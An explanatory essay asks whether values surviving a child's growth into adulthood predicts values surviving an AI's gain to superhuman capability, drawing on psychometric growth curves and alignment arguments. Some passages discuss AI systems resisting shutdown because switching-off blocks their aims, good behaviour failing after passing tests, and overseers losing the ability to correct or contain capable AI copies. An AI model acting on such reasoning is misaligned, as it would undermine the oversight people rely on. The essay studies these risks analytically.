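# Whether a child's growth to adult ability resembles a jump to superhuman AI

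## The argument from growing up and the comparison it rests on

The alignment problem in artificial intelligence is the problem of giving an AI the values its makers or overseers intended and keeping those values in place as it becomes more capable. One argument for optimism about the second part comes from how children grow up. Small children can do very little, but over about twenty years they learn to talk, plan, lie, drive and earn money, and most still become reasonably decent adults. By the time they are strong enough to do real harm, they mostly still have the kindness they picked up early and still refuse to do what they learned not to do. If values can survive that much growth in a person, perhaps they can survive a large growth in an AI's abilities. This argument can be called the developmental analogy.

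The argument from growing up depends on distinguishing capability from values. Capability is what a person or system can get done, across tasks, when it tries. Values are what it aims at and what it refuses to do. Weak and powerful systems alike can have excellent or terrible values, and alignment concerns only the values. People worry most about superhuman AI, which would outperform the best human experts at most kinds of mental work. It would therefore fall outside the human range, which is the spread of ability from newborns to the most able adults. Overseers are those who watch a learner and correct it, such as parents and society for a child, or developers and regulators for an AI.

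The comparison of machines with children goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that one might build something like a child's mind and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. *Formal Raising* (2026) recounts that Turing traced the adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience, and that he accepted the teacher might not fully understand what goes on inside the pupil. But Turing was asking how to produce an adult mind, so his proposal bears on how capability grows and hardly at all on whether values last.

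Later writers extended the comparison to control. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses a version by Glenn, the head of the Millennium Project, a futures-research group. Glenn matches today's narrow AI with small children, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with a person's breadth of competence) with teenagers, and superintelligence with adults, who need the least parental control. The last pairing is odd because a grown child ends up as the parents' equal, whereas a superintelligence would be far more capable than the people who raised it. Matching it with an adult assumes that this extra ability makes no difference.

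### The argument in four steps

Laid out as premises, the developmental analogy runs like this:

1. Between infancy and adulthood a person's capability rises greatly.
2. Through that rise the person's values mostly hold.
3. An AI's rise in capability is like the child's in the respects that bear on whether values hold.
4. So there is reason to expect an AI's values to hold as its capability rises.

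One can object to the claim that children's values hold, since newborns have hardly any values to keep, adolescents overturn some of what their parents taught them, and a minority of people grow up cruel. But we can grant the claim here, because if the argument fails even then, how well children turn out doesn't matter for the conclusion about AI. That leaves the third premise, that the two gains in ability are alike "in the respects that bear on whether values hold". Most of the difficulty is in that phrase, because a child and a language model differ in many ways, and many of those differences are irrelevant to that question.

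The conclusion is also only about keeping values, not acquiring them. A child who learned cruelty early and stayed cruel would support it just as well. So even if the developmental analogy is sound, it helps only with an AI whose values were right to begin with.

### Who reasons this way, and how strongly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes arguments from analogy that aim to give their conclusion some degree of probability from those that aim only to show that the conclusion deserves investigation. Most people who compare AI with children are closer to the second aim than a quick reading of their arguments suggests.

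*Position Paper* (Minai, 2025) gives the most direct recent version of this argument. Minai argues that people learn values in stages, at a level that fits what they can think and do at the time, and that those values continue to constrain their choices as their capabilities grow. A child who learns not to throw tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and a dog needs house-training before its behaviour gets complicated. Minai wants developers to follow this pattern by teaching an AI values at every stage of its training.

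Developers currently take a different approach. They start with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. They correct its conduct afterwards, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to reward. Minai likens this to civilizing an adult raised by wolves, with the added difficulty that this adult already knows a great deal. So on his own account, the analogy does not cover models trained in the usual way. He also expects it to have limits for models trained differently. An AGI could go on learning for much longer than a human lifetime, and its "factory settings" for good behaviour might be diluted or deliberately abandoned. He hopes at most for what he calls bounded alignment, meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. If AGI becomes significantly more intelligent than people,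 he thinks we may be no more able to constrain its attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), by Aydin and colleagues, also criticizes late correction. It suggests raising a model much like a child, on training material arranged in a chosen order and framed as first-person experience, so that the model could not function without its values. The paper presents this as an idea to consider, not a worked-out method. The proposal to make AI development more like childhood is some evidence that Aydin and colleagues do not think the two are already very alike.

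The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope drew on people for a different argument in 2022. They argued that human beings are the only general intelligences with values that anyone can examine. Every person who cares about a friend or a dog does so because of some real process inside a brain, and they thought researchers would do better to work out that process than to theorize about idealized machines. They imagined a visiting alien who reports that its species solved alignment by training "protein computers". The alien has forgotten the details and cannot promise that the method works above human intelligence, but it leaves behind a few billion finished specimens, which anyone serious about alignment would study. Turner and Pope explicitly rejected the inference that because alignment works tolerably for people and dogs, it will probably work for something slightly superhuman.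 They claimed only that a mechanism exists and is worth finding, and they left the question of whether it scales until after someone finds it.

Pope went further in 2023, in a long reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that advanced AI is nearly certain to destroy humanity. Pope treated childrearing as an important analogue of training an AI, and supported this by comparing brains and AI models part by part. Yudkowsky had recommended the habits of computer security, where one assumes that an attacker will find every flaw. Pope pointed out that this attitude would serve a parent badly, and said he would rather learn from the one process known to give a general intelligence good values. This comes much nearer to asserting the third premise, though not as a guarantee, since Pope at the time put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 percent.

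In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik observes that people already face an alignment problem with their children. Each generation has to produce intelligent, autonomous beings who share its values. But Gopnik does not count unchanged values as success. Every generation meets a slightly different world, and caregivers do their job partly by giving children a protected place to invent new goals, so children can revise or even reject their parents' values. Gopnik says the result has served the human community "by and large" and "at least, so far". This offers little reassurance to a developer who wants an AI to keep exactly the values it started with. The parent in her account is also stronger than the helpless child, whereas a superhuman AI would be stronger than the people responsible for it.

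Some writers base policy recommendations on the comparison. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* recommends aligning an AI at the start and gradually reducing the alignment as the AI develops, just as parents give a growing child more autonomy. This makes sense only if the two kinds of growth are alike, so the third premise has practical consequences.

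However, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills carry over to unfamiliar situations better than the aims its makers intended. He reasons that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every sum about bags of apples. A system that keeps improving therefore tends to become generally competent. It could use that competence for many different aims, and nothing comparable pulls it towards the intended ones. Almost any aim is also easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off, so growing skill works against the restraints that training put in.

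Soares expects good behaviour to break down fairly abruptly, at what he calls a "sharp left turn", after tests that look fine. He imagines a company that trains its systems in games and simulations to follow instructions and accept shutdown. The company finds that they also answer moral questions well and concludes that alignment was easy. Then a system becomes competent far outside its training and stops behaving well.

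Soares's main example is natural selection, which led our ancestors to leave descendants by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented contraception. Soares called this history the only real case of developing intelligence that anyone can observe, and an early reader asked him whether raising a child was another. Pope would say that it is, and that it is the better case because a child remains the same learner while growing up. Natural selection never moved a single trained learner from old surroundings into new ones. It produced new learners, and people who grow up in the modern world form their values there.

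That seems right, and it somewhat weakens the example. It does less to weaken the reasoning about a free parameter, which does not depend on the example. Soares offered that reasoning as a summary of his view, not a full defence. Childhood may also be a weak test of it, because the trouble is supposed to start when a system becomes competent far beyond the conditions it learned in, and children mostly grow up in the same kind of world they will live in as adults.

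### Three ways for an AI to become more capable

A capability gain is the difference in capability between a learner's earlier and later states, or between an AI model and its successor. For an AI, the term covers three quite different events, and childhood resembles some of them more than others.

The first kind of gain in ability happens during training. An AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Over pretraining and reinforcement learning, a single set of weights goes from useless to competent, so this gain is the closest in form to growing up. The question is whether the values the model picks up early in training last through the later stages.

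Most talk of AI progress refers to the gain between models, where a developer releases one model and then a better one some months later. If the developer trained the successor from scratch, no single model grew more capable, and the developer's method of instilling values has to work on the successor too. The closest family comparison would be parents who raise a second, much more gifted child the same way they raised the first. That the first child's values stayed steady as she grew is only indirect evidence about how the second will turn out.

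A system can also gain ability after release, by continuing to learn at work or by improving itself. The strongest form is autonomous learning, in which the system finds, checks and keeps new ideas without outsiders supplying new data or training. This resembles the life of an adult who has left home, and the worry about factory settings applies here. Developers have usually frozen a model's weights before releasing it, but Pope noted that this is a choice. Continuous updating costs more and lets malicious users feed the model bad material, but neither problem rules it out in principle. A system that keeps learning also causes its own distribution shift, a change between the situations it was trained on and those it later meets, because each new ability leads it into new ones.

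A claim that values stay steady can be true of one of these gains and false of another. For example, a model might keep its values throughout training but lose them after a year of learning by itself. It is also not obvious how to compare the size of any of these gains with the growth in ability during childhood. That would require an interval scale, where equal differences mean the same amount everywhere, as they do for degrees of temperature but not for school ranks.

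### When a difference between two cases matters

Listing differences between a child and an AI is easy but proves nothing by itself. Counting similarities and differences doesn't show how strong an analogy is, because some of them are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do the same.

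Mary Hesse's 1966 account is one of two that help explain what makes similarities between cases relevant. She required that, in the known case, the shared features be causally linked to the further feature one hopes to find in the new case. She also required the similarities to be observable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers too strict. Finally, she required that nothing essential to the known case has turned out to be missing from the new one. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. On Hesse's view, they could no longer justify that analogy once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to how the fluid worked.

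Paul Bartha's 2010 account requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the projected one. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no "critical disanalogy" to prevent it. The connection need not be causal, since in mathematics it may be a proof. For a child's values it presumably is causal, and then both accounts lead to the same working rule, that a difference between the child and the AI weakens the analogy only if it affects the cause that kept the child's values steady.

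An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose a thousand patients take 50 milligrams of a painkiller every day without harm, and we want to know whether 500 milligrams a day is safe. If the larger dose comes in a blue tablet, that difference is irrelevant. Whether the tenfold increase matters depends on why the small dose was harmless. Suppose the liver can clear up to 100 milligrams a day. It easily clears 50, but a dose of 500 leaves 400 milligrams in the body after the first day and 800 after the second, which puts the patient in danger. Suppose instead that the drug acts only by occupying one type of receptor, and that 50 milligrams already fills every receptor of that type. Then the extra 450 milligrams have no effect. The tenfold increase makes it wrong to infer safety from the small dose in the first case, but not in the second. We can't tell from the thousand patients which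 case is true, because they all took 50 milligrams.

A doctor in that position would look into the mechanism or test intermediate doses. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a compound chemically similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it might also kill pain, but it took tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people to confirm this.

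Some differences between a child and an AI can strengthen the argument from growing up. Developers can inspect a model's weights and rerun its training with changes, but parents can do neither with a child. If values stay steady because of correction, that difference counts in the AI's favour.

### What might keep a child's values steady

Nobody has a full account of why values last through childhood, so the rule has to be applied to a list of possible causes. Four seem worth checking: inborn drives, learned concepts, correction by other people, and limited power. All four are present throughout an ordinary childhood, so, as with the thousand patients, observing ordinary children does little to separate their effects.

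Children are born with drives such as hunger, curiosity, attachment to caregivers and a wish for approval. Learning builds on these drives without replacing them, and they may keep a person's values stable while everything else about the person changes. AI models lack such drives unless training happens to produce something similar. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* suggests that the leanings a model gets from its architecture and pretraining are a rough counterpart. Some critics think the whole comparison fails here. They argue that evolution gave people empathy because it helped them survive and reproduce, and no AI goes through that history. Turner replied that how a mechanism arose is a separate matter from how it works, since engineers built aircraft without repeating the evolution of birds.

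Learned concepts are a second possibility. A child who understands what cruelty is, and has come to dislike it, can later recognize it in situations she never met when small, such as a contract or a rumour. Language models learn the same concepts from human text. Pope emphasizes that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for natural selection to attach their desires to, while an AI will have a concept of human values during its training. But concepts may not stay whole as capability grows. Wanting sex and having children went together for most of history, until contraception separated them and people kept having sex but made children optional. People surveyed beforehand might not have said that this was what they valued, though in hindsight it is easy to say that it always was.

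Children are also constantly corrected by other people. Parents, teachers, friends and eventually the courts respond to bad behaviour, and for most of childhood they are more capable than the child. They can usually tell when a six-year-old is lying. If a child's values hold because other people keep correcting them, then an AI's overseers must still be able to see what to correct. This gets harder as the AI becomes better than they are at the work they are checking.

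The remaining possible explanation for adult decency is limited power. No adult, however gifted, can win every conflict by force, so most people need the goodwill of others. Anyone may fall ill or lose their money, which gives even the strong a reason to support norms that protect the weak. Critics of the developmental analogy rely heavily on this explanation, and say they would not expect decency from a person who had learned from birth that he could settle any dispute by destroying his opponent. Defenders answer that parents have enormous power over small children and mostly love them, and that some people care a great deal about animals that can do nothing for them in return. Both observations seem true, and they suggest that limited power is not the whole explanation. Drives, concepts and correction could all shape what a person wants, while a lack of power may only restrain what the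 person does. To the extent that limited power explains why adults behave decently, growing up preserved their conduct but not necessarily their values, which might look different if they were no longer restrained.

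## How much a child gains on the way to adulthood

The developmental analogy assumes that a person's capability rises greatly between infancy and adulthood. Nobody doubts this, but "greatly" is too vague for comparing a child's gain with an AI's. IQ, the best-known measure of intelligence, doesn't help make it more precise.

### Why IQ and mental age cannot measure growth

An IQ score ranks a person against others of the same age. Test makers try the test on a large sample, then set the average for every age at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An average child therefore scores 100 at five and again at fifteen, despite having learned to read and multiply in between. As Reynolds and Turek (2012) point out, a five-year-old with an IQ of 100 does not have the same level of intelligence as a twenty-year-old with an IQ of 100.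 The same person would get a lower raw score at five than at twenty.

This scoring removes growth on purpose, since a school psychologist wants to know whether a child is behind other children. But here we want to measure growth. *The corpus callosum as anatomical marker of intelligence?*, a study of brain development, recorded both IQ and the plain proportion of correct answers for nearly 500 participants. The proportion of correct answers explained at most 42 percent of the variation in IQ.

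One could instead compare everyone with a single age group. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* scores people aged 16 to 89 against 20-to-34-year-olds, which shows how abilities change over adult life. But this method doesn't work for small children. A three-year-old and a five-year-old would both fail nearly every item on an adult test, so the test couldn't show any difference between them.

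Mental age, an older measure, does rise as a child grows. A child who performs like the average eight-year-old has a mental age of eight, whatever the child's real age. Early testers calculated IQ by dividing mental age by real age and multiplying by 100. Children gain much more ability between five and six than between fifteen and sixteen, so a year of mental age is not a fixed amount of ability. Mental age, like school grades, is therefore not an interval scale.

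The idea stops working altogether in adulthood. Suppose the average score on some test rises to 60 by age sixteen and then stays there. An average forty-year-old then has a mental age of sixteen, and the old formula gives them an IQ of 40.

In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone called mental age a failure and said that the two definitions then in use led to the same ambiguities. Under the first, the mental age for a score is the age at which that score is average. In the invented test, a score of 60 would then belong equally to ages sixteen, thirty and forty-five, and a score of 75 would belong to no age. Under the second, mental age is the average age of the people who get that score, so the mental age for a score of 60 would depend on how many adults the testers happened to include.

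*At what Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?*, also from 1926, describes the finding by Lewis Terman and others that the average American soldier could not get beyond the tests for children of 13 or 14. Some people concluded that intelligence stops developing at that age. Cyril Burt, who examined London schoolchildren, objected that ordinary urban adults could on average manage the tests he had devised for 16-year-olds. He thought it unlikely that intelligence grows in regular stages up to 14 and then abruptly stops. Even if psychologists had agreed on the age, they would not have known from it how much ability a person has gained by then.

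### One scale for people and problems

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model that avoids this problem. It places people and test items on the same scale, people by their ability and items by their difficulty. A person's chance of success on an item depends only on the difference between the two.

The model uses odds, which compare the number of successes with the number of failures. Someone who solves an item three times out of four has odds of 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is likelier and negative when failure is. The Rasch model then consists of one equation:

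log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

If two people attempt the same item, the difference between their log-odds of answering correctly equals the difference between their abilities, because the item's difficulty cancels out. So in principle, testers should find the same difference whether they use easy items or hard ones.

The Woodcock-Johnson tests, a widely used American battery, report results on a version of this scale called the W scale. The online textbook chapter *Relative Proficiency*, from Individual Psychometrics, gives the conversion:

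W = 500 + 9.1024 × ability in log-odds units

The constant is 20 divided by the natural logarithm of 9, which means that each gain of 10 points triples the odds of success on any given item. If a girl has 1 to 1 odds of solving a puzzle (50 percent), a gain of 10 points raises her odds to 3 to 1 (75 percent), and a gain of 20 points raises them to 9 to 1 (90 percent).

A gain of 10 points has the same effect anywhere on the scale, whether the task is blending speech sounds in kindergarten or doing calculus in college. This lets testers compare people who couldn't sensibly take the same test. Suppose eight-year-olds score 15 points above five-year-olds on items that suit both ages, and twelve-year-olds score 15 points above eight-year-olds on harder items. The twelve-year-olds are then 30 points above the five-year-olds, even if no single item suits both groups.

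### From age five to the peak

In 2002, McArdle, Ferrer-Caja and colleagues published growth curves on this scale in *Comparative Longitudinal Structural Analyses of the Growth and Decline*. They used 1,193 Americans aged 2 to 95, each of whom took many of the Woodcock-Johnson tests twice, typically about two years apart. The researchers combined these short spans from different people into one curve, without following anyone from childhood to middle age. They also adjusted for the few points that people gain from having seen a test before.

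McArdle and colleagues' curve for broad cognitive ability, an average over seven kinds of mental skill, rises steeply in childhood, peaks at about age 26 and then slowly declines. Its published parameters imply a score of about 473 for the average five-year-old and about 518 for the average person at the peak, a gain of 45 points. About 25 of those points come between ages five and ten, 13 between ten and fifteen, and 7 in the eleven years after that. Two simpler models fitted to the same data put the gain from age five at about 40 and 43 points, so the result doesn't depend much on the shape of the curve.

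A gain of 45 points multiplies the odds of success by about 140. If the average 26-year-old solves an item 90 percent of the time, the average five-year-old solves it about 6 percent of the time.

Another way to judge the gain is to compare it with the differences among adults. At the peak age, the standard deviation of broad ability is 8.6 points once measurement error is removed, so the gain from age five to the peak is about 5.3 adult standard deviations. If adult scores follow a bell curve, a range that wide, centered on the average, contains about 99 percent of adults. On an IQ scale based on young adults' scores, the average five-year-old would score about 20, which is below the lowest score that most adult tests can give.

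The same calculation for separate abilities gives different results:

| Ability | Gain from age five to peak (W points) | Adult standard deviation (W points) | Gain in adult standard deviations | Age at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad cognitive ability | 45 | 8.6 | 5.3 | 26 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 54 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 23 |
| Oral vocabulary | 87 | 18.5 | 4.7 | 36 |
| Short-term memory | 48 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 24 |
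| Processing speed | 71 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 25 |
| Long-term retrieval | 21 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 18 |

Short-term memory here means holding words or sentences in mind for a few seconds, and it is closely related to working memory. Processing speed is how quickly someone does very simple tasks. Long-term retrieval is storing information and recalling it later by association, such as remembering names.

Vocabulary shows the largest gain in points, but adults differ so much in vocabulary that its gain is smaller than the gain in speed when each is divided by the spread among adults. The figure for broad ability is higher than most of the others partly because the gain is divided by a smaller spread. Broad ability is an average over seven skills, and a person who is far above average in one skill is usually closer to average in another, so these averages vary less than scores on most single skills.

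The abilities also level off at different ages. By fifteen, the average child has made nearly 90 percent of the gain in short-term memory that occurs between age five and the peak, about 86 percent of the gain in speed, and only about three-quarters of the gain in vocabulary. Vocabulary peaks at 36 and then hardly falls for decades. Reasoning peaks early and then declines, but so slowly that adults take about eleven years to lose as much as a child gains in one.

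Other research supports this division. Tucker-Drob (2009) summarizes earlier work as showing that abilities presumed to have a biological basis peak in late adolescence or early adulthood, while those based on knowledge grow until middle age or later. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* reports that successive editions of the Wechsler tests, the best-known adult IQ tests, have consistently shown knowledge of words and facts increasing through late middle age, while working memory and speed start to decline earlier.

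Because of these differences, McArdle and colleagues warn against describing development with a single number. When they fitted the same curve to reasoning and vocabulary, allowing only the scale to differ, the fit became much worse. They consider the broad score a convenient average, not a valid measure of a single growing ability. It is therefore safer to say that a child gains between two and six adult standard deviations after age five, depending on the ability, than to treat 5.3 as exact.

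### What the scale leaves out

These figures start at five because the evidence is weaker for younger children. McArdle and colleagues had 163 participants aged two to five, and only a few of them took the tests for all seven skills. Depending on the model, the gain in broad ability from age two to the peak is 48 to 71 points, or about 5.5 to 8 adult standard deviations.

The first two years are missing from these curves. The Rasch method links ages through test items that suit both neighbouring age groups, but infant and adult tests share few items, so the links at the youngest ages are weak or absent. An infant test might check whether a baby looks for a toy hidden under a cloth, while an adult test might ask for the meaning of a rare word. The method also requires the tests to measure the same ability at every age. McArdle and colleagues assumed this for ages 2 to 95 without checking it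 themselves, and the earlier checks they relied on began with children in kindergarten. The gain from birth is surely larger than the gain from age five, but these curves don't show how large it is.

The scale also has no natural zero, so we can compare the sizes of two gains in ability, but we can't say that someone has become ten times as able. In the painkiller example, we could call one dose ten times the other because zero milligrams means no drug. The ability scale is centred on 500 points at age ten, according to *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, which describes a later edition of the tests. The makers could have chosen any other number. With the centre at 500, an adult who scores 518 would seem 10 percent more able than a five-year-old who scores 473. If the makers had set the ten-year-old average at 100, the same two people would score 118 and 73, and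 the adult would seem 62 percent more able.

How two gains compare depends on the measure chosen. Two gains of 10 points are equal in that each triples the odds of success on a given item, but they may not be equally important in life. Learning to follow a two-step instruction and learning to follow a legal argument might each take 10 points, yet the second could give a person far more power over other people. It is also unclear whether anyone can place an AI on such a scale.

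The tests also don't measure physical strength, money, the right to sign contracts, or skill at persuading people. Adults have much more of all of these than five-year-olds do, and all of them affect how much harm a person can do. If the analogy with AI counts these as part of capability, the child's gain is larger than the test scores show.

### Two-year-olds and apes

Comparing small children with other species gives a rough idea of the ability children start with. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantity and cause, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts is larger. The social tasks tested learning from others, communicating, and working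 out what someone is looking at or trying to do.

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, but the children did about twice as well on the social ones. These are the percentages of correct responses, with a few individual tasks that differed sharply:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward after it changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
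| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Locating a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that human children are born with a skill for learning from other people, not with more of every mental ability than apes have. They think this early skill lets children acquire the other abilities from their culture. They also mention another explanation, that the special human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better than the apes on the causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool.

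The percentages need careful reading because participants could succeed at most of the physical tasks by guessing. With two cups, a participant who knows the answer on 36 percent of trials and guesses on the rest would average 68 percent correct. Guessing narrows the measured gap between better and worse performers, and it helped much less on the social tasks. The stick task also consisted of a single attempt.

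Humans also designed and ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant effect of using a human partner instead of another ape, and that the children were shyer than the apes during testing. Many of the apes were also not fully grown. The chimpanzees ranged from 3 to 21 years old, with an average of 10, and the orangutans averaged 6. A group of only adult apes might have scored differently.

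Moll (2017) raises a deeper objection, that children learn from other people what objects are for and how to use them, so their physical reasoning is already a product of culture. She therefore considers it a mistake to treat physical reasoning as a separate ability that children share with apes and that human social life doesn't affect. If she is right, the equal scores don't show that the children and the chimpanzees reasoned in the same way.

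Equal success by children and chimpanzees is enough to estimate the size of the gain. At two and a half, after a year or so of talking, children do about as well as chimpanzees on practical problems about objects, and much worse at using a stick. Younger babies presumably do worse than chimpanzees on nearly everything. Before being taught written numbers, the children, some of whom will go on to learn calculus, had about the same sense of quantity as the apes, so Herrmann and colleagues suggest that human mathematics has a "great ape 'starting point'".

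A gain within the human range can be large, because the range includes children as well as adults. On physical reasoning, its lower part overlaps with the range of chimpanzees. An ordinary child crosses most of the human range while growing up. This gain is easy to underestimate because adults seem so similar to one another compared with other animals. Someone who thinks that growing up is a poor guide to AI therefore can't argue that a child's gain is small just because it stays within human limits.

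## How much further a gain to superhuman AI would reach

If large gains in capability are more likely than small ones to disturb values, the analogy with child development weakens the further a superhuman AI is above the human range. How far above it is depends on whom the AI has to outperform to count as superhuman and on how wide the human range is. It is also doubtful that a child's gain and an AI's can be measured on the same scale.

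### Better than whom, and in what way

People use "superhuman" and related words for at least three levels of ability, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes examples of each. At the lowest level, an AI matches or beats a typical adult. Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", is close to this. At the second level, an AI outperforms the best human experts. I. J. Good described this in 1965 when he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Nick Bostrom used the same standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he added a third level, "strong superintelligence", for a system vastly more capable than all of humanity combined.

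The first level requires no more than a child achieves. The second is harder to judge but can be roughly compared. From age five to the peak, a child's broad cognitive ability rises by about 5.3 adult standard deviations. If adult scores follow a bell curve, the most able person in a million is about 4.8 standard deviations above average. Going from average adult to one in a million would then be a slightly smaller gain than the one nearly every child makes.

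However, this understates what the second level requires. The bell curve may not hold so far from the average, and tests of broad ability don't measure the decades of specialized knowledge that make someone an expert. An AI that beat the best expert in every field would also have to combine the skills of thousands of specialists, which nobody has ever done. Standard deviations don't help with the third level, because they describe differences between individuals.

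Bostrom also distinguished three ways in which an intellect could be superhuman, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts summarizes in *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on his book. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that divide up the work. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at the rest. In Grace's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one.

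Children get much faster as they grow, but they still think with neurons, and Bostrom estimates that a digital mind's components could be ten million times faster than those. The collective form has hardly any counterpart in childhood. A developer can copy a finished model as often as the hardware allows, whereas a child can only learn to work with other people. Childhood most resembles the quality form. A four-year-old can't follow a mathematical proof however much time she has, but at twenty she may find it easy.

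This difference partly favours AI. Speeding up a model or running a thousand copies of it doesn't change its weights, so nothing inside the model could have changed its values. The copies might still behave badly as a group, and people might be unable to keep up with them. A gain in quality usually takes new training, which can change values along with abilities. So childhood resembles the kind of gain that puts values most at risk, and we can learn little from it about gains in speed or number of copies.

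*How Smart Are Humans?*, a self-described free speculation published online, argues that AI may gain less in quality than many people expect. We tend to believe that minds far above ours are possible because we seem so far above other animals. But much of our lead may come from language, which lets people exchange complex ideas and build on what earlier generations knew. If a species either has language or lacks it, nobody can gain it a second time, and AI might end up as "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". The finding that two-year-olds do no better than chimpanzees on physical problems fits the suggestion that much of our lead comes from language.

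One reader replied that AI could improve on language itself, because copying an AI passes on everything it knows, whereas it is notoriously hard to train a student to the level of an unusually accomplished person. The essayist agreed that unchecked AIs would still end up with most of the power on Earth. But he thought people would find a crowd of geniuses easier to control than a single incomprehensible mind, since they could stop the copies from communicating and still get useful work from each one. The reader answered that a group of AIs far smarter than any group of people would be about as hard to oversee as one very intelligent AI. This seems right if the copies work together, but the essayist proposed stopping them from communicating.

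### The dispute over how wide the human range is

Yudkowsky thinks the range of human intelligence is tiny. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he contrasts the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, with one he prefers. On his scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, the last two almost together, and the line continues far to the right. He argues that all human brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, so Einstein's can differ from the village idiot's only in small adjustments, while a chimpanzee's differs from both by much more. He also thinks evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, so even Einstein was doing physics with a brain poorly suited to it, which would leave a great deal of room for intelligence above his.

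Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, agrees with Yudkowsky that human brains are nearly identical in design, but denies that we should therefore expect an AI to go from below the least able adult to above Einstein almost at once. The cleverest people may have better-working examples of the same design. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow one might have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair. Someone building a first car from nothing can't conclude that, once it reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be as fast as the best in the yard, because it lacks most of the design work that even a slow rocket car shares with a fast one.

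Grace adds that we should expect people to vary in intelligence no matter how hard the brain was to design. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people carry more of them than others. The differences in intelligence among people are therefore weak evidence about how much work it takes to make a mind more intelligent.

The blogger Scott Alexander compares the two views in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He had once found Yudkowsky's picture convincing, partly because of the board game Go. In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. But the records Grace had collected from several fields mostly showed slower progress. Chess programs took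 about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo.

Alexander considers several explanations for why the human range looks so wide in these records. One is that people may play chess with brains that evolved for other things. He compares this to a child whose powerful gaming computer can only run Minecraft, so the child must build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A weak player would then use very little of the brain's power and a strong player much more. But driving uses abilities that brains evolved for, and self-driving cars also seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. Another explanation is that programs may be far above us at some parts of a task and far below us at others, with the average falling within the human range, though he finds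 it surprising that this would happen so often.

The last explanation is that the range of human intelligence really is enormous. Alexander imagines an IQ scale for all animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The average person would then be closer to a mouse than to Einstein. As weak evidence, he notes that brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in one sample of 46 men, and that chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The largest and smallest human brains in the sample therefore differed by 450 cubic centimetres, compared with a gap of 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. He leans towards this explanation mainly because he has trouble thinking of a better one.

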